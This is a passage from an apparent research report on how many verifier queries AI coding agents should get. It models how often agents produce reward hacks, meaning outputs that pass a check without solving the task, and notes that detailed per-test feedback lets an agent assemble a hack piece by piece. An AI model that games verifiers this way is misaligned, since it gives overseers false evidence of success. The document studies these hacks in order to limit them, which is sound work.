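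Feedback can matter more on long software projects. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 12 models extend existing programs over several stages. The models completed 51.6% of tasks when given only new requests and 64.1% when also given failure reports. Yet they fully fixed only 15.4% of failed stages within the two corrections allowed, and 11.4% of features that had worked failed a later check. In *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (2026), teams of agents wrote applications from scratch over three rounds, and the score rose in 82% of the steps from one round to the next.

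Some of the strongest models need less outside feedback. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) reports that average scores rose from 58% to 65% over three rounds without feedback, and to 73% with it. Feedback made very little difference for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

In open-ended research, much of the improvement tends to come early. *CoEvoBench* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave AI models 24 hours to improve a small agent by retraining it and rewriting its software. When a model succeeded, its first submission for scoring typically brought about three quarters of the total gain. *SynAct* (2026), which rewrites an agent's instructions after each round of feedback, got at least 70% of its best gain from the first round in half of its settings. But in another setting, the gain grew from 11.4 points after one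 round to 20.6 after six.

Later rounds can also produce worse candidates. *RSIBench-Data* (2026) followed 23 cases in which an agent kept working after reaching its best score. In 18 of them, the last candidate was worse than the best one. Keeping the best-scoring version avoids this loss, but it also favors candidates that scored well by luck.

Models can both overfit and make real progress even under a strict cap. In *Quant-Arena*, Qian, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had nine models write stock-trading programs. Each model could test at most five programs on data from 2022 and 2023 before submitting one for a sealed test on 2024. This raised the average score by 10.4 points on the earlier years and 5.7 points on 2024, compared with writing a single program without feedback. Markets change from year to year, so overfitting may not fully explain why the gain was smaller on 2024.

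GPT-6 Astra gained about 16 points on both periods, mainly from a rule to hold cash when the market was falling. The rule first appeared in its fourth program, so a cap of three could easily have prevented it.

### Feedback on unfinished work

An extra query helps far more if the verifier can judge unfinished work. Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, consider a generator that writes 0 or 1 with equal probability and must produce a string of *D* zeros. If the verifier checks only finished strings, each one is right with probability 1/2^*D*, so the generator must write 2^*D* strings on average, or *D* × 2^*D* symbols.

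Now suppose the verifier checks, after each symbol, whether the string so far could still be completed correctly. The search then needs two tries per position on average, or 2*D* symbols in total. For *D* = 20, that is 40 symbols instead of 21 million. A cap of 100 queries would give the first search about a 0.01% chance of success and would hardly affect this one.

A cleverer search can't always make up for missing feedback. Botta and colleagues prove that, without such a verifier, some tasks require every method to make at least 2^(*D* − 1) calls to the generator. For other tasks, a finished answer is quick to check, but finding one is as hard as choosing items whose weights add up to an exact total, a problem with no known fast solution in general.

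A real verifier makes mistakes about unfinished work, so the savings will be smaller in practice. Separate results for each test are a rough version of this kind of feedback, and they also help an agent build a hack piece by piece. But replacing them with one overall pass or fail could make a large honest task practically impossible.

### A stopping rule

Suppose the verifier has rejected an agent's first *n* − 1 tries. Let *g*ₙ be the probability that try *n* produces a genuine solution, and *h*ₙ the probability that it produces an accepted hack. Let *c* be the harm of a hack divided by the value of a success, so *c* = 10 means that one hack cancels out ten successes. Another try is worth allowing while

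*g*ₙ > *c* × *h*ₙ.

If each try also uses compute, the developer adds the cost of that compute to the right-hand side. Looking one try ahead is enough as long as *g*ₙ/*h*ₙ keeps falling.

It does fall in the earlier example, where the agent can solve 90% of tasks (*g* = 0.2, *h* = 0.001) but not the other 10% (*g* = 0, *h* = 0.01). Before try *n*, the solvable tasks still running make up 0.9 × 0.799^(*n* − 1) of all tasks, and the unsolvable ones 0.1 × 0.99^(*n* − 1). The rule becomes

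0.18 × 0.799^(*n* − 1) > *c* × [0.0009 × 0.799^(*n* − 1) + 0.001 × 0.99^(*n* − 1)].

If a hack is as harmful as a success is valuable, the agent should stop after 25 tries. If a hack is ten times as harmful, the agent should stop after 14. If it is more than about 95 times as harmful, even the first try does more harm than good.

Making hacks ten times as harmful shortens the search by only 11 tries, because each failed try lowers the odds that the task is solvable by about 19%, and 11 failures lower them roughly tenfold. A developer who can't decide between *c* = 1 and *c* = 10 could choose a cap of 20. Per 100 tasks, this would lose the equivalent of 0.3 successes if *c* = 1 and 2.4 if *c* = 10.

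With *c* = 4, the best cap in this example is 18. Stroebl and colleagues found that a cap of five or fewer was best for real programs, probably because their models solved the easy tasks within a few tries.

### Why the numbers are fragile

The best cap can depend heavily on the hack rate on unsolvable tasks, which is hard to measure. The table varies only this rate and leaves the rest of the example unchanged.

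| Harm of one hack, in successes | Best cap if 0.1% of tries at unsolvable tasks are hacks | Best cap at 1% | Best cap at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 25 | 25 |
| 10 | 24 | 14 | 5 |
| 50 | 15 | 5 | 0 |

In the top row, the cap is no lower at 10% than at 1%. At 10%, the agent has already hacked most of the unsolvable tasks by try 25, so few are left to protect.

A developer who finds no hacks in 100 attempts at unsolvable tasks still can't rule out a hack rate of about 3%, so with *c* = 10 the best policy could be anything from a cap of nine tries to no cap.

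The best cap also depends on how likely each try is to solve the task honestly. Suppose 10% of tasks are solvable but hard, with a 2% chance of a solution and a 0.1% chance of a hack on each try, while 80% are as easy as before and 10% are still unsolvable. The best cap rises from 25 to 58 with *c* = 1, but stays at 14 with *c* = 10, which lets the agent solve only about a quarter of the hard tasks. These calculations also assume that tries are independent, whereas an agent that learns from feedback may get better at solving the task, hacking it, or both.

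A small pilot with correct labels can replace some of the guesswork. Iyengar's planning method uses such a pilot, typically with 8 to 64 samples per task, to divide a computing budget between drawing answers and checking them. In six tests on new tasks, its plans came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short on at least one test. But the method treats wrong answers as worthless rather than harmful, so a developer would have to add the harm from hacks to the calculation.

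The number of tries can also vary from prompt to prompt. In *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025) attach a penalty to generating each new candidate and learn from the scores so far when to stop. Their method matched best-of-N with 15–35% fewer candidates. It relies on a reward model's scores, so it saves compute but doesn't distinguish a good answer from one the reward model scores too highly.

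### A tighter limit or a better verifier?

The table uses the same example to compare the two ways of spending effort. It shows results per 100 tasks, assuming that a hack does ten times as much harm as a success does good and that the improved verifiers still accept every honest solution.

| Verifier | Cap on tries | Solved | Hacked | Solved minus 10 × hacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 89.6 | 6.79 | 22 |
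| Original | 14 | 85.7 | 1.74 | 68 |
| Blocks half of the hacks | 100 | 89.8 | 4.17 | 48 |
| Blocks 90% of the hacks | 100 | 90.0 | 1.00 | 80 |
| Blocks 90% of the hacks | 24 | 89.5 | 0.28 | 87 |

If a developer can block only half of the hacks, tightening the cap works better. Blocking 90% works better than the tighter cap and loses no solutions. The verifier hardening described earlier came fairly close to 90% on Terminal Bench when the code stayed hidden. With 90% of hacks blocked, the best cap rises from 14 to 24, so a better verifier also lets honest agents work for longer.

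A better verifier matters most in long searches. Iyengar proves that accepting wrong answers lowers the success rate by at most N × *f*, where N is the number of tries and *f* is the average chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer. If *f* is 0.1%, the loss over ten tries is at most one percentage point, so a better verifier would help little unless a hack is much worse than a failure.

Better tests can also improve honest work directly, which a cap can't do. *ExecCritic* (2026) trained one agent to write tests and another to repair software using the test results. On SWE-bench Verified, feedback from these tests raised the share of bugs fixed from 68.3% to 72.6%, and even better tests might raise it by up to five more percentage points.

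In a blog post, Beren argues that developers usually put far less computing and effort into verifiers than into the models they check. Beren suggests verifiers that keep an archive of past hacks and use it to write new tests, along with expensive audits of a small random sample of outputs that seem fine. Beren calls these proposals speculative and warns that a verifier trained to catch an agent out may start failing honest work over trivial faults.

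### Where to put the limit

A developer doesn't have to ration every check equally. The table compares five designs, which can also be combined.

| Design | What it protects against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Free use of visible tests, with a few pass-or-fail queries to a held-out gate | Programs tailored to the visible tests | Little guidance when the gate rejects honest work |
| One budget per task, shared by all agents and kept through restarts | Many small budgets adding up to a large one | One stuck agent can use up the budget |
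| New tests after each use | Anything the agent learned from earlier answers | More tests to write, or less precise scores |
| One check of the final winner on unseen data | Accepting a false winner | Problems come to light only after the work is done |
| Human review of anything accepted late | Hacks on tasks the agent can't solve | Reviewers' time |

The first design suits coding agents best, because they can debug freely and the gate reveals very little. By the counting argument, five pass-or-fail answers can raise the chance of finding a hack in the gate by at most a factor of 32. Xiao and colleagues use a similar arrangement. They provide full details on visible tasks, only scores on a second set, and no feedback from the final test.

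An agent should also choose its best candidate before using the gate. Under REUSE, a method by Sun and colleagues that returns only decisions, a candidate needs eight straight wins in the first round if it is submitted alone and eleven if the gate compares eight candidates.

Switching to new tests removes the advantage the agent gained by learning about the old ones, but when the supply of tests is fixed, each score is based on fewer of them. Suppose a developer has 1,000 tests and the program passes 90% of them. A score on all 1,000 has a standard error of about one percentage point. If the developer splits them into ten sets of 100 and uses each set once, each score has a standard error of three points.

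Google Cloud advises users of AlphaEvolve, a system that improves programs by repeatedly changing and scoring them, to hide the scoring code from the model, fix the random seeds, and check winning programs on held-out data after the experiment. Fixed seeds prevent a program from winning just because it was rescored until it got a high score by chance. A program can still happen to suit those seeds, which is why the final check is useful. If the winner fails and the developer sends the agent back to try again, the check has become another verifier query.

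Reviewing late acceptances makes it possible to keep the genuine solutions among them. In the example with 14 tries, raising the limit to 100 would produce about nine more accepted outputs per 100 tasks, five of them hacks and four genuine solutions. A person who can reliably tell them apart would recover the four solutions by reviewing all nine outputs. This is a human version of the budgeted audits used in training.

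### An experiment that would measure the trade-off

None of the studies above varies the query budget and feedback detail separately while counting both hacks and genuine solutions. An experiment could do this with easy, hard and impossible coding tasks. Agents would have unlimited use of some visible tests and a limited number of queries to a verifier on a separate machine. Researchers would grade the results with a third set of tests that gives the agents no feedback, much as Zhao and colleagues do with their hidden tests.

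The budgets could be 3, 10, 30 and 100 queries, each combined with four kinds of feedback: pass or fail, an overall score, a result for each test, and full error logs. A 17th group, with a single query, would need only one kind of feedback because it arrives after the work is over. All groups should have the same computing time and the same option to report an impossible task, so that they differ only in the number of queries and the kind of feedback.

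Each group needs its own runs, with the budget stated at the start, because agents that know about a cap plan around it, as Anthropic's researchers found with their weak-to-strong agents. Running every agent for 100 queries and checking what it had produced after 3, 10 and 30 would take fewer runs, but it wouldn't show how agents plan around the smaller caps.

Researchers should grade every submission, not only the last, because this gives direct estimates of *g*ₙ and *h*ₙ for the stopping rule. They should count only rounds that took place. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) describes a coding experiment that stopped each run once a submission passed and recorded perfect scores for the remaining rounds. Counting those rounds as failures to improve made the stronger model look worse. People should also read a sample of the accepted programs that fail the final tests, to separate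 deliberate exploits from honest but incomplete work.

The number of runs needed depends on how often the agents hack. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in the hacking rate from 10% to 5% takes about 430 runs per group, or 7,300 in all. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% would take about 4,700 runs per group, or 80,000 in all. The models that hack least now do so in about 1% of runs on some tests, so it makes sense to start with models that hack more often.

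A developer could then find the better budget for any value of *c*. Suppose cutting the budget from 100 queries to 30 prevents four hacks per 100 tasks and loses six genuine solutions. The lower budget is better if a hack does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a genuine solution does good.
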